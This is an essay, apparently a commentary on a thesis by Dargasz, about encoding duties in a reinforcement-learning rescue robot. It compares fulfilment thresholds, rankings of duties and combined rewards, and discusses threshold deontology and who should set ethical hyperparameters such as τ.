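An agent with a combined reward does add them. Suppose it earns 1 for each person rescued and loses 1 for a push, with a discount factor of 0.9. Several people are clinging to a raft, in no danger of drowning, and the agent can pull the whole raft ashore in one move. If it pushes a bystander off the bridge, it can do this on the fourth step, when each rescue is worth 0.729. If it waits, it can do this on the fifth, when each is worth 0.656. Pushing therefore gains about 0.073 per person. With 13 people the total gain is 0.95, less than the penalty of 1, so the agent waits. With 14 it is 1.02, so the agent pushes the bystander into the river to get the 14 people ashore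 one step sooner. An agent with separate thresholds and τ = 0.6 waits in both cases, because waiting meets the threshold for rescue and breaks no rule.

Keeping the duties separate also has a drawback. If waiting would be fatal, no action fulfils both duties, so the robot follows its ranking whether one life is at stake or a hundred. The combined-reward agent would let one person drown but would push the bystander to save two, because two rescues outweigh the penalty. Many people who reject consequentialism would still want the number of lives at stake to affect the decision.

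A single scale also lets one situation affect the agent's choices in unrelated ones. Dargasz calculated that the moral rewards needed a weight of 0.53 against the delivery if every run began from the same state, but 3.56 if the calculation covered every state. The increase came from a state in which the agent is about to deliver its package and has to turn back for someone in the water. The agent then applies that weight to every other choice between its task and its duties.

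### Best effort already depends on outcomes

The strongest objection to Dargasz's warning is that the strict robot already judges rescues by their expected return. The strict rule and the threshold rule differ only in how high a return they require. Dargasz notes in a footnote to the thesis that consequentialist accounts support the best-effort reading. If anything, the strict rule is closer to ordinary consequentialism, which demands the best available outcome. Any consequentialism in the use of expected return entered the design with the rescue network, before anyone proposed a threshold.

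One can defend the rescue network without being a consequentialist. Any duty to bring something about requires some forecasting, so even a strict Kantian who has promised to return a book by Friday will check the train times. Estimates can help an agent choose the means even if they are not what makes the act right. On this reading, the network is a tool for finding the movements that carry out a rescue.

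The threshold is harder to defend in this way because it depends on the size of the return as well as on which action has the highest. If a designer doubled the reward for a rescue, the best action would stay the same, but more actions would exceed 0.6. In nearly hopeless cases, setting off at once fulfils the duty under the strict rule, but its return can be too low to meet a fixed threshold.

This affects how to evaluate the robot. Dargasz argues that although the strict robot made fewer rescues in the more dangerous river, this did not show that it had behaved less ethically, because it had followed good reasons there too. Dargasz treats a poor return as a sign that the judge may need to reconsider the rules, and prefers evaluations in which people assess the robot's decisions and can also inspect its reasoning. But if a threshold on expected return defines fulfilment, a low return is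 direct evidence of failure. The warning therefore has some basis, although the threshold extends a commitment already in the design.

The threshold also lets the robot give up part of a rescue's value for the bystander's sake. This resembles a consequentialist trade-off, except that the robot never measures what the bystander gains. It accepts any loss as long as the rescue's value stays above τ. A Kantian who thinks one duty may limit another could accept this too.

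### Rewriting duties as outcomes

Some philosophers think the line between consequentialism and its rivals matters much less than it seems to, because almost any moral theory can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe for this, which counts whatever features of an act are relevant under a theory among the act's consequences. If a theory requires you to keep promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if it absolutely forbids breaking them, a broken promise becomes worse than any amount of other harm. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the method works for every plausible theory. One could rewrite the rule against pushing this way by ranking every outcome in which the robot pushes someone below every outcome in which it does not.

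The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* points out that the recipe also works in reverse. Utilitarianism becomes a Kantian theory if we assume that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. This changes the explanation but not the verdicts. Critics of the recipe think the explanation is what matters. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, this is only because breaking them is wrong, whereas a consequentialist rewrite says that breaking them is wrong because broken promises are bad. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* also holds that whether we can rewrite a theory matters less than whether we should.

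Someone can rewrite a deontological theory as a ranking for purely practical reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar does so only to apply decision theory when information is incomplete. An engineer who trains a rescue network by reward could give the same reason.

Brown also shows that the recipe has limits. If consequentialism means that an act is right exactly when it brings about the best outcome on some single ranking, a theory has to meet three conditions:

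- **Agent neutrality:** the verdict on a set of options does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is wrong whenever x is available.

A rule against violating one person's rights, even to stop somebody else from violating two people's, is not agent-neutral. The robot's rule against pushing is such a rule, because it forbids the robot's own pushes but does not require it to minimise pushes by other robots. Defenders of the recipe usually respond by giving each agent its own ranking of outcomes, but Brown replies that this leaves no single good for everyone to maximise.

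Brown's example for dominance is a satisficing theory on which an outcome is acceptable if it contains at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, choosing the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, choosing the one worth 80 becomes acceptable, even though the option worth 100 is available in both cases.

We can apply Brown's conditions to the tests for the duty to rescue, taken alone, using an action's expected return in place of the value of its outcome.

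| An action passes if its return is | Can a ranking reproduce the test? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The highest available | Yes | The ranking is the return itself |
| Above a fixed τ | No | Sometimes no action passes |
| Above τ or, if none is, the highest available | Yes | The ranking is the return, capped at τ |
| At least 80% of the highest | No | It breaks dominance |

The remedy for a robot that gives up when no rescue is good enough is to have it compare actions by min(Q, τ). The robot then maximises a capped return.

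A theory does not always deserve credit for resisting the recipe. Suppose the strict robot ranks the rule against pushing first, and a locked gate keeps it off the bridge for one step. The fastest rescue then starts with waiting, which pushes nobody, so the robot has to wait and may not leave to deliver its package. If the gate is unlocked, the fastest rescue starts with a push, so the two duties conflict and the rule against pushing wins. The duty to rescue no longer applies, and the robot may leave, even though it could still wait and then save the person. This pattern breaks dominance, so no ranking of outcomes can reproduce it, but it is a fault in the design rather than a sign of respect for duty. A threshold of 0.6 removes the fault because waiting then fulfils both duties whether or not the gate is locked.

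### When consequences override a duty

*Threshold deontology* uses a threshold for a different purpose. On this view, as Cook describes it, a moral constraint holds until the consequences of keeping it become bad enough, and then you may break it. Dargasz illustrates the problem this view addresses with the case of a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb that will kill thousands. A strict deontologist refuses to torture the terrorist to find the bomb. A threshold deontologist might permit torture to save thousands, but not to save two.

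| | Fulfilment threshold | Threshold deontology |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent compares with the limit | The expected return for the duty itself | The harm that would come from keeping the duty |
| What happens above the limit | The duty counts as fulfilled | The duty gives way |
| Example at the bridge | Waiting a step counts as rescuing | The robot may push someone if enough people would otherwise drown |

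No value of τ can produce the exception in the last row. If waiting is fatal, its return is 0 whether one person drowns or a hundred, and 0 fails at every threshold. The judge would have to write the exception into the rule, for instance by teaching the robot not to push anyone unless more than five people will otherwise drown.

A combined reward can imitate that exception. Suppose the penalty for a push is 4 and the robot can reach everyone on the fourth step. The robot then lets five people drown but pushes the bystander to save six, because six rescues are worth 4.37, which is more than the penalty. With the same penalty, it would also push the bystander to spare 55 people on the raft one extra step in the water. A threshold deontologist can avoid this by holding that only deaths count towards the limit.

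Critics have asked whether threshold deontology is really a form of deontology. Cook defends it as one against Smilansky. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd 2018) explains a different complaint from Larry Alexander, who considers the thresholds arbitrary additions that serve only to save the theory from counterexamples. Whether the theory counts as deontology depends largely on how high the threshold is. If slight inconvenience were enough to override the rule against pushing, the rule would hardly be a constraint.

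### The right act for the wrong reason

The combined-reward agent at the bridge waited for the bystander and then saved the person in the water, as many people would want. Baum and colleagues call an action *justifiable* if the moral reasons that exist favour it overall, and *justified* if the reasons the agent itself has favour it. The agent's waiting may well have been justifiable, but it was not justified in their sense, because the agent had estimates of reward and no reasons.

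Knoks and Slavkovik draw a similar distinction with an example about charity. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying "gets things right", but someone who does the same because it looks good, or because most doctors have brown eyes, does not.

An agent's reasons have practical uses, even if a swimmer it rescues may not care about them. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that "it maximized the reward" is an uninformative justification, and that we expect more from machines than from people, whom we often trust when they say they thought something was right. Reasons also make it easier to correct a mistake. If Dargasz's robot ignores a drowning person, the judge can name the fact it overlooked. With a combined reward, an engineer has to change a number, retrain the agent and see what else has changed.

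Knoks and Slavkovik consider whether the rewards themselves could be the agent's reasons, with a positive reward counting as a reason for an action and a negative one as a reason against it. They see two difficulties. First, there are usually several reasons for and against an action, but the reward is one number. Second, reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and we should not expect them always to add up. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is pleasant but unhealthy, and a single number doesn't record both facts. Giving morality its own reward function separates it from the agent's other goals, but Knoks and Slavkovik note that this still allows only one kind of moral reason.

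Knoks and Slavkovik compare two existing designs on this basis. In one, Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. One policy came from demonstrations of good behaviour, another maximised the score, and a further component switched between them. The rewards the agent inferred from the demonstrations included a penalty of 0.97 for eating a ghost, but also a bonus of about 0.003 for eating a dot, which has nothing to do with ethics. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that this design does not clearly separate morality from the game.

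They prefer recent work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values by priority, so that an agent can have several moral reasons. Their main reservation is that the ranking never changes, although a promise may outweigh another person's welfare in some circumstances and not in others.

By these standards, a separate threshold for each duty is better than a combined reward. Each duty keeps its own return, and the threshold makes a fixed ranking less rigid. The weakness is that when the robot idles for no reason at the entrance to an empty bridge, its reason theory will still list the duty to rescue as binding and fulfilled.

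The threshold also requires judges to agree on more than they did before. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish why it is right to help, which is that people are dying, from why that fact is a reason to help. A utilitarian will explain the second by the suffering and a Kantian by the dignity of the people concerned. Judges who disagree about this explanation can still teach the robot the same rescue rule, but they are less likely to agree on τ. A utilitarian might set it by comparing the harm of a delay with the harm of a push, while a Kantian might deny that any expected return can show whether the robot has treated the swimmer with respect. This seems to be the most serious form of Dargasz's worry, because the reason theory had allowed the judges to leave their disagreement unresolved.

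### Leaving the threshold out

Dargasz's safeguard is that it must remain possible to set no threshold at all, but that is hardly an option for moral constraints. Dargasz accepts that if a trained network estimates the danger, someone has to decide which estimates count as safe. A limit of 0 would block any harmless move that the network scored slightly above 0, which might leave the robot unable to move, while a limit of 1 would have let some collisions through. But this limit applies to the risk of breaking a rule, and deontologists need some way to handle that risk whether or not they use machines.

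A judge can leave out τ for moral goals, but the design then returns to the strict rule. This suits a judge who wants the fastest possible rescue but does not help one who objects to measuring rescues by their outcomes, because the robot then has to maximise the quantity that this judge distrusts.

That judge needs a definition of rescue that does not mention return. The earlier design by Baum and colleagues allows this because it identifies each duty with a set of action sequences and attaches no values to them. A judge could count as a rescue any sequence in which the robot moves towards the person at every step, unless somebody is in the way, and then pulls them out. The network could still help the robot choose among those sequences, but its estimates would no longer determine whether the robot had done its duty. However, someone has to specify the sequences for every situation, which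 is manageable on a seven-by-seven grid but much harder on a real river.

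## Where should the threshold be stated, and who should set it?

Few designers could list every acceptable rescue by hand, so most would have to set a numerical threshold. Dargasz considers three places to put it: the test of whether an action fulfils a duty, the ranking of the duties, and the wording of the duty to rescue. The robot could wait for the bystander under any of these designs, but its explanation for waiting would differ.

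| Where the standard appears | What the robot would report while it waits |
|---|---|
| In the test of fulfilment | It is fulfilling both duties, and they do not conflict |
| In the ranking | The duties conflict, and not pushing comes first because there is time to wait |
| In the duty itself | It is going to rescue the person before they drown, which does not conflict with not pushing |

### Hurrying while standing still

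Dargasz often words the duty as one to *hurry* to the rescue. If τ is 0.6 and waiting a step has an expected return of 0.656, waiting counts as hurrying, and the explanation given for a robot standing at the edge of the bridge will be that it is hurrying to save someone.

Dargasz warns that such an explanation could mislead people and undermine their trust unless it includes the threshold. The robot would have to add that it treats waiting as a rescue because 0.656 is more than 0.6. That is accurate, but a passer-by would learn very little from it, since the number depends on the discount factor and the size of the reward. It would be clearer to say the robot considers a rescue within five steps soon enough. A full explanation would also include how close the decision was. If the person had been one step further away, waiting would have fallen below the threshold, and a robot that ranks rescue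 first would have pushed the bystander.

Hiding the threshold in the test also makes it hard to correct. Suppose a judge thinks the robot should have gone at once, and tells it that it had a duty to rescue because someone was drowning. The robot already has that rule and treats it as binding. In Dargasz's program, the robot disregards feedback about a duty it has correctly recognised, so repeating the criticism would not change τ.

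The design by Jahn and colleagues is better at directing such complaints. When its adviser objects to an action, the module that reasons about duties checks whether it permitted the wrong kind of action or the robot's action was not of a permitted kind, then passes the criticism to the module responsible. A complaint about waiting could reach the part of the program that classified waiting as a rescue, but somebody would still have to decide how that part should change its threshold.

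### A rule about the ranking

Putting the number in the ranking avoids the misleading explanation. It also lets judges teach the robot a verdict that depends on how much time is left, which they cannot do if the ranking is fixed. Suppose a judge criticises a robot with a fixed ranking for waiting when waiting was fatal, and later for pushing when there was plenty of time. The robot learns from the first case that rescue outranks not pushing, and from the second the opposite. Dargasz's published algorithm adds each new ranking and never deletes an old one, so each rule defeats the other and only the empty set of rules passes the test. The robot would then have no duties and could push the bystander just to deliver its package.

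Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* offers a solution in which the agent works out the ranking by the same kind of reasoning it uses to work out its duties. Every rule has a name, so other rules can refer to it. The agent can then use a rule to infer from a fact that one named rule outranks another. Horty calls such a set of rules a *variable priority default theory*. The theory also includes some general truths about rankings, such as that no rule outranks itself.

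Dargasz suggests two rules of this kind for the bridge:

- **Time to spare:** if some action that pushes nobody has an expected return for the rescue above τ₁, the pushing rule outranks the rescue rule.
- **No time to spare:** if there is no such action, the rescue rule outranks the pushing rule.

Waiting has a return of 0.656, which is above the threshold τ₁ = 0.6, so there is time to spare. The robot tests candidate sets of rules as before, but each set now supplies its own ranking. The set containing the pushing rule and the time-to-spare rule passes because its ranking defeats the rescue rule. The set containing the rescue rule and the time-to-spare rule fails because the same ranking defeats the rescue rule. The set containing only the rescue rule fails because it leaves out the time-to-spare rule, which applies and is not contradicted by anything. The robot therefore has a duty not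 to push.

Here the number is part of a rule that the robot can display. A judge can reject the rule, change its number, or choose not to teach it.

Unfortunately, the formulas in the thesis give the reverse of the ranking that its prose describes. They read

prem → d₁ ≺ d₂

¬prem → d₂ ≺ d₁

where "prem" is the condition that there is time to spare, and d₁ ≺ d₂ means that rule 2 outranks rule 1. In the chapter that sets out the robot's reasoning, rule 1 is the pushing rule and rule 2 is the rescue rule. The results are as follows:

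| | Time to spare | No time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| As the prose describes | The robot does not push | The robot pushes and goes to the rescue |
| As the formulas read | The robot pushes and goes to the rescue | The robot does not push, and the person may drown |

The slip probably arose because the introduction to the thesis numbers the two rules the other way round, and the formulas are correct with that numbering. The mistake would be easy to notice in use, since the robot would report that it had put the rescue first because there was time to wait. A badly chosen τ in the test of fulfilment would not produce such an obviously wrong explanation.

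Even the corrected rules don't make the robot wait. They check that a safe action with good prospects exists but don't require the robot to take it. In this design, only the best rescue action counts as rescuing, and that action is the push. Once the pushing rule takes priority, the robot has no remaining duty to rescue and goes back to its delivery.

In Dargasz's worked example, the delivery takes the robot one field to the left. From there, the best rescue action is to step back to the bridge, which pushes nobody, so the duty to rescue binds again and the robot returns. If the bystander never moves and the robot cannot see how long the swimmer has left, it could go back and forth between the two fields until the swimmer drowns. To prevent this, the judge would need to add a duty to take the best rescue action among those that push nobody.

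### Before they drown

Dargasz points out that a judge who intuitively sets the threshold at the last moment when the robot can still save the person has a different duty in mind, and that it would be more straightforward to state that duty as rescuing the person before they drown, instead of as quickly as possible. In a world without chance, a threshold just above zero could give the same verdicts if the robot could see the time left, because a late rescue earns nothing. But people know what to expect from a robot that must rescue someone before they drown, which they couldn't work out from a threshold of 0.01.

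The new wording does not cover everything the old one did. If the bridge is clear, the rescue takes four steps, and the person can stay afloat for 15, then the robot may spend 11 steps on other things while the person struggles in the water. If the person is stuck but cannot drown, the rule does not apply, and the robot may leave them there.

Dargasz's ranking of three duties avoids both losses by keeping the old wording alongside the new. The deadline rule (pull drowning people out before they drown) comes first, the pushing rule second, and the speed rule (pull anyone in the water out as quickly as possible) third.

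The table applies this ranking to a robot at the entrance to the bridge, four steps from completing a rescue. For now, the robot can see how long the person has left.

| Bridge | Person in the water | Rules that bind | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 steps left | Deadline and speed | Sets off at once |
| Bystander in the way | 15 steps left | Deadline and pushing | Stays off the bridge |
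| Bystander in the way | 4 steps left | Deadline | Sets off and pushes |
| Clear | Stuck, cannot drown | Speed | Sets off at once |
| Bystander in the way | Stuck, cannot drown | Pushing | Stays off the bridge |

The deadline rule is clearly better for a drowning person, because it forces the robot to set off when four steps remain. A robot with a fixed fulfilment threshold may wait forever for a bystander who never moves.

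However, the deadline rule would need its own rescue policy. Under the policy that Dargasz trained, the agent would first pull out the bystander it had just pushed in, and would miss the deadline it had pushed the bystander to meet.

Deadlines that can no longer be met are also a problem. With three steps left, no action can save the person in time. Under Dargasz's definition, a duty that no action fulfils conflicts with every other duty. Because the deadline rule ranks highest, it defeats the pushing rule, and the bystander would lose protection for the sake of a rescue that cannot succeed. A judge would have to add that the deadline rule lapses once it is too late.

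The last row of the table shows a gap in the protection for someone who is merely stuck in the water. Dargasz says the speed rule also covers the duty to pull people out eventually, since a robot that hurries will reach them. But the speed rule does not apply while a bystander is blocking the bridge, so the person stays in the water for as long as the bystander stays on the bridge.

Adding "pull them out eventually" as a fourth rule would not help, whatever its rank, because the robot could wait any finite time without breaking it. If the robot tests one step at a time, the judge has to either replace "eventually" with a time limit or teach the robot to ask the bystander to step aside.

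The ranking also implies a position in the old dispute over whether doing harm, such as pushing someone into a river, is worse than allowing harm, such as leaving someone to drown. Many philosophers think it is, and Dargasz mentions this view without endorsing it. A judge who accepts it might rank the pushing rule above the deadline rule, and the robot would then let a person drown if the only way to reach them in time was to push somebody else.

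### When nobody knows how long is left

In Dargasz's main experiments, the robot could not see how long people would stay afloat, and neither could a lifeguard at a real river. Dargasz therefore says that the robot should wait if there is *likely* enough time, which raises the question of how likely it must be.

Suppose a person in the water has a 10% chance of drowning at each step. The rescue succeeds 73% of the time if the robot sets off now and 66% of the time if it waits a step. If the duty is to be certain of saving the person, no action fulfils it. If the duty is to give them the best chance, only setting off now fulfils it, so the robot pushes the bystander. If a 60% chance is enough, waiting also fulfils the duty, but the judge has then reintroduced a threshold.

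This threshold is better than the original because it involves no discounting, so a judge can understand it without knowing how the robot was trained.

A threshold does not prevent endless waiting if the robot applies it afresh at every step. A plan to wait ten times before setting off would have only a 25% chance of success. A 60% threshold on the whole episode, starting when the robot notices the person, would rule out that plan and allow only one wait.

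Rules without numbers still need a threshold. A judge could teach the robot to prioritise not pushing whenever the swimmer is calm, but some part of the program must then decide which swimmers count as calm. Jahn and colleagues describe an AI therapist that must report a risk of self-harm if the harm is foreseeable, and this rule also needs a limit for what counts as foreseeable.

In a later version of the example, the patient announces a plan to hurt themselves and asks the therapist not to intervene. The ranking does not determine whether to report the danger or respect the wish, so both are permitted. The module that chooses actions may then estimate how real the danger is and whether an intervention would succeed. That module therefore makes the decision, possibly without anyone having stated a standard for it.

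### An ethical setting among technical ones

A *hyperparameter* is a setting that engineers choose before training, such as how quickly a network adjusts its estimates. Dargasz argues that the programmer should not be the one to set an *ethical* hyperparameter such as τ, because doing so is a moral choice as well as a technical one.

The same argument applies to two numbers that Dargasz did set as a programmer, the shield's limit of 0.8 and the discount factor of 0.9. If a judge chose τ and an engineer later adjusted the discount factor to improve training, the engineer would have changed the moral standard even though τ stayed the same.

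### Learning the number from cases

Dargasz would like the judge to teach the robot its thresholds case by case, as it learns its reasons, but leaves open how this would work. One simple method is to treat each verdict as a limit on τ. If the judge accepts a wait with an expected return of 0.656 but objects to one with a return of 0.430, τ must be at least 0.430 and below 0.656. Each further case at the midpoint of the remaining range would halve it, so three more cases would narrow it to about 0.03.

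The method assumes that the judge's verdicts depend only on expected return. If the judge accepts a slow but certain crossing and rejects a faster, riskier one with the same return, no value of τ fits both verdicts, and asking for more verdicts would not help. The robot would need separate limits for delay and danger.

Courts face a similar problem when they follow precedent. A judge who wants to depart from an earlier decision has to point to a relevant difference between the cases. Likewise, when a new verdict contradicts an old one, a robot could ask its judge what the difference is. It could then learn the answer ("that crossing might have killed her") as a new reason.

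Verdicts can also reflect luck. In Dargasz's formal definition, the judge evaluates an action using only the state in which the robot took it, not the outcome. But a human judge who has just watched someone drown may object to the robot's decision to wait, even if it was sensible at the time, and the robot would then raise its threshold for a bad reason. Asking for the verdict before revealing the outcome would reduce this problem.

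However, judges need to know the odds, and a judge who sees the odds in a simulated river may teach the robot a standard that suits only that simulation. The cases used to teach a threshold should therefore be based on real accidents as far as possible.

A well-chosen threshold is of little use if the reward measures the wrong thing. Dargasz wrote the rescue reward by hand and suggests two alternatives:

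- **Learning the reward from people:** the robot infers it from human judgements of its behaviour, a method known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The judge could then teach the robot both what a rescue is and how good a rescue has to be.
- **Deriving the reward from a formula:** a designer states the duty in *linear temporal logic*, which has terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and a program turns the formula into a reward.

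For example, a designer could write that the person stays alive until they are out of the water. The standard reading of "until" requires the person to get out eventually, so this covers people who are stuck as well as people who are drowning, but it does not require the robot to hurry.

Dargasz sees a possible trade-off between the two methods. A robot trained on a formula may find better strategies than its judge would think of, but people may not recognise those strategies as rescues. One could therefore start with a formula and revise it based on feedback.

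### Who should decide?

Handing the decision to a moral judge only helps if the judge has a right to make it. Dargasz objects to letting just any person or group impose their convictions, and is also wary of public opinion. If popularity is all that makes a standard legitimate, the designers have implicitly accepted a form of ethical relativism, where what is right depends on what people approve of. Dargasz suggests including ethicists among the judges and giving the robot some initial rules that many moral theories support.

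Jahn and colleagues give the final say to an adviser, such as a user, an expert committee, a set of principles that comes out of public debate, or a mixture of these. This flexibility is useful for an architecture, but the owner of a delivery robot would still not know whom to ask.

The people whom the robot puts at risk have a strong claim to help set the threshold. A lower threshold lets the robot wait longer, which protects people on the bridge but increases the risk to people in the water. If those who cross the bridge every day outnumber those likely to fall in, a majority could vote for a low threshold out of self-interest. The conflict is less serious if the residents who cross the bridge are also the ones who might fall in. Children and visitors would still need someone to speak for them.

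*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) discusses the same question on the larger scale of AI regulation. It proposes that regulators set a maximum failure rate for each category of high-risk AI system. Developers would have to show that their system meets this rate before deploying it. The paper argues that the public should determine the rate through structured deliberation, and that neither engineers nor companies certifying their own products can do so. It compares this task to that of the experts who agreed on a standard of one in a billion for aviation.

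According to *Bounding the Black Box*, no major jurisdiction has yet set such rates for AI. Emergency response is especially difficult because people used to rely on instinct, so society has no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one. For a rescue robot, those deliberating would therefore have to create a standard, whereas in other fields they could write down an existing one.

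Experts on the most advanced general-purpose AI models also favour outside control. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry should not set risk limits by itself, partly because companies, sectors and countries differ in how much risk they will accept. It cites a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. These experts had large-scale risks to society in mind, so the survey is only indirect evidence about a robot on a bridge. But a delivery company has a similar conflict of interest, since it gains from a standard that lets its robots finish their deliveries first.

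Developers have so far done little to consult the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they do this, and gave one company 0% on the criterion because it found no evidence that the company had consulted either.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports proposals to involve the public, for example through panels of different interested groups. It also describes a difficulty for such panels, since frontier developers usually set limits on a model's capabilities as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. A threshold on expected return is also a proxy. A panel of residents could debate how long someone may be left in cold water, or what extra risk of drowning is acceptable to avoid pushing a bystander, but could hardly debate whether τ should be 0.6 or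 0.7.

Some developers assess how much risk their system adds to a baseline instead of setting an absolute limit. A delivery company might likewise promise that its robot will do at least as well as a human courier. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers choose different baselines. The choice would matter here too, because a robot could be better at saving a drowning person than a courier who cannot swim and still be far worse than a lifeguard.

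The people affected by the threshold need to be able to challenge it, whoever sets it. Jahn and colleagues criticise systems that combine moral and practical goals in a single network because such systems give people no clear point at which to object. A published threshold would provide one. Someone whom the robot left in the river while it waited could then ask whether the robot had met the threshold and whether the threshold was fair.
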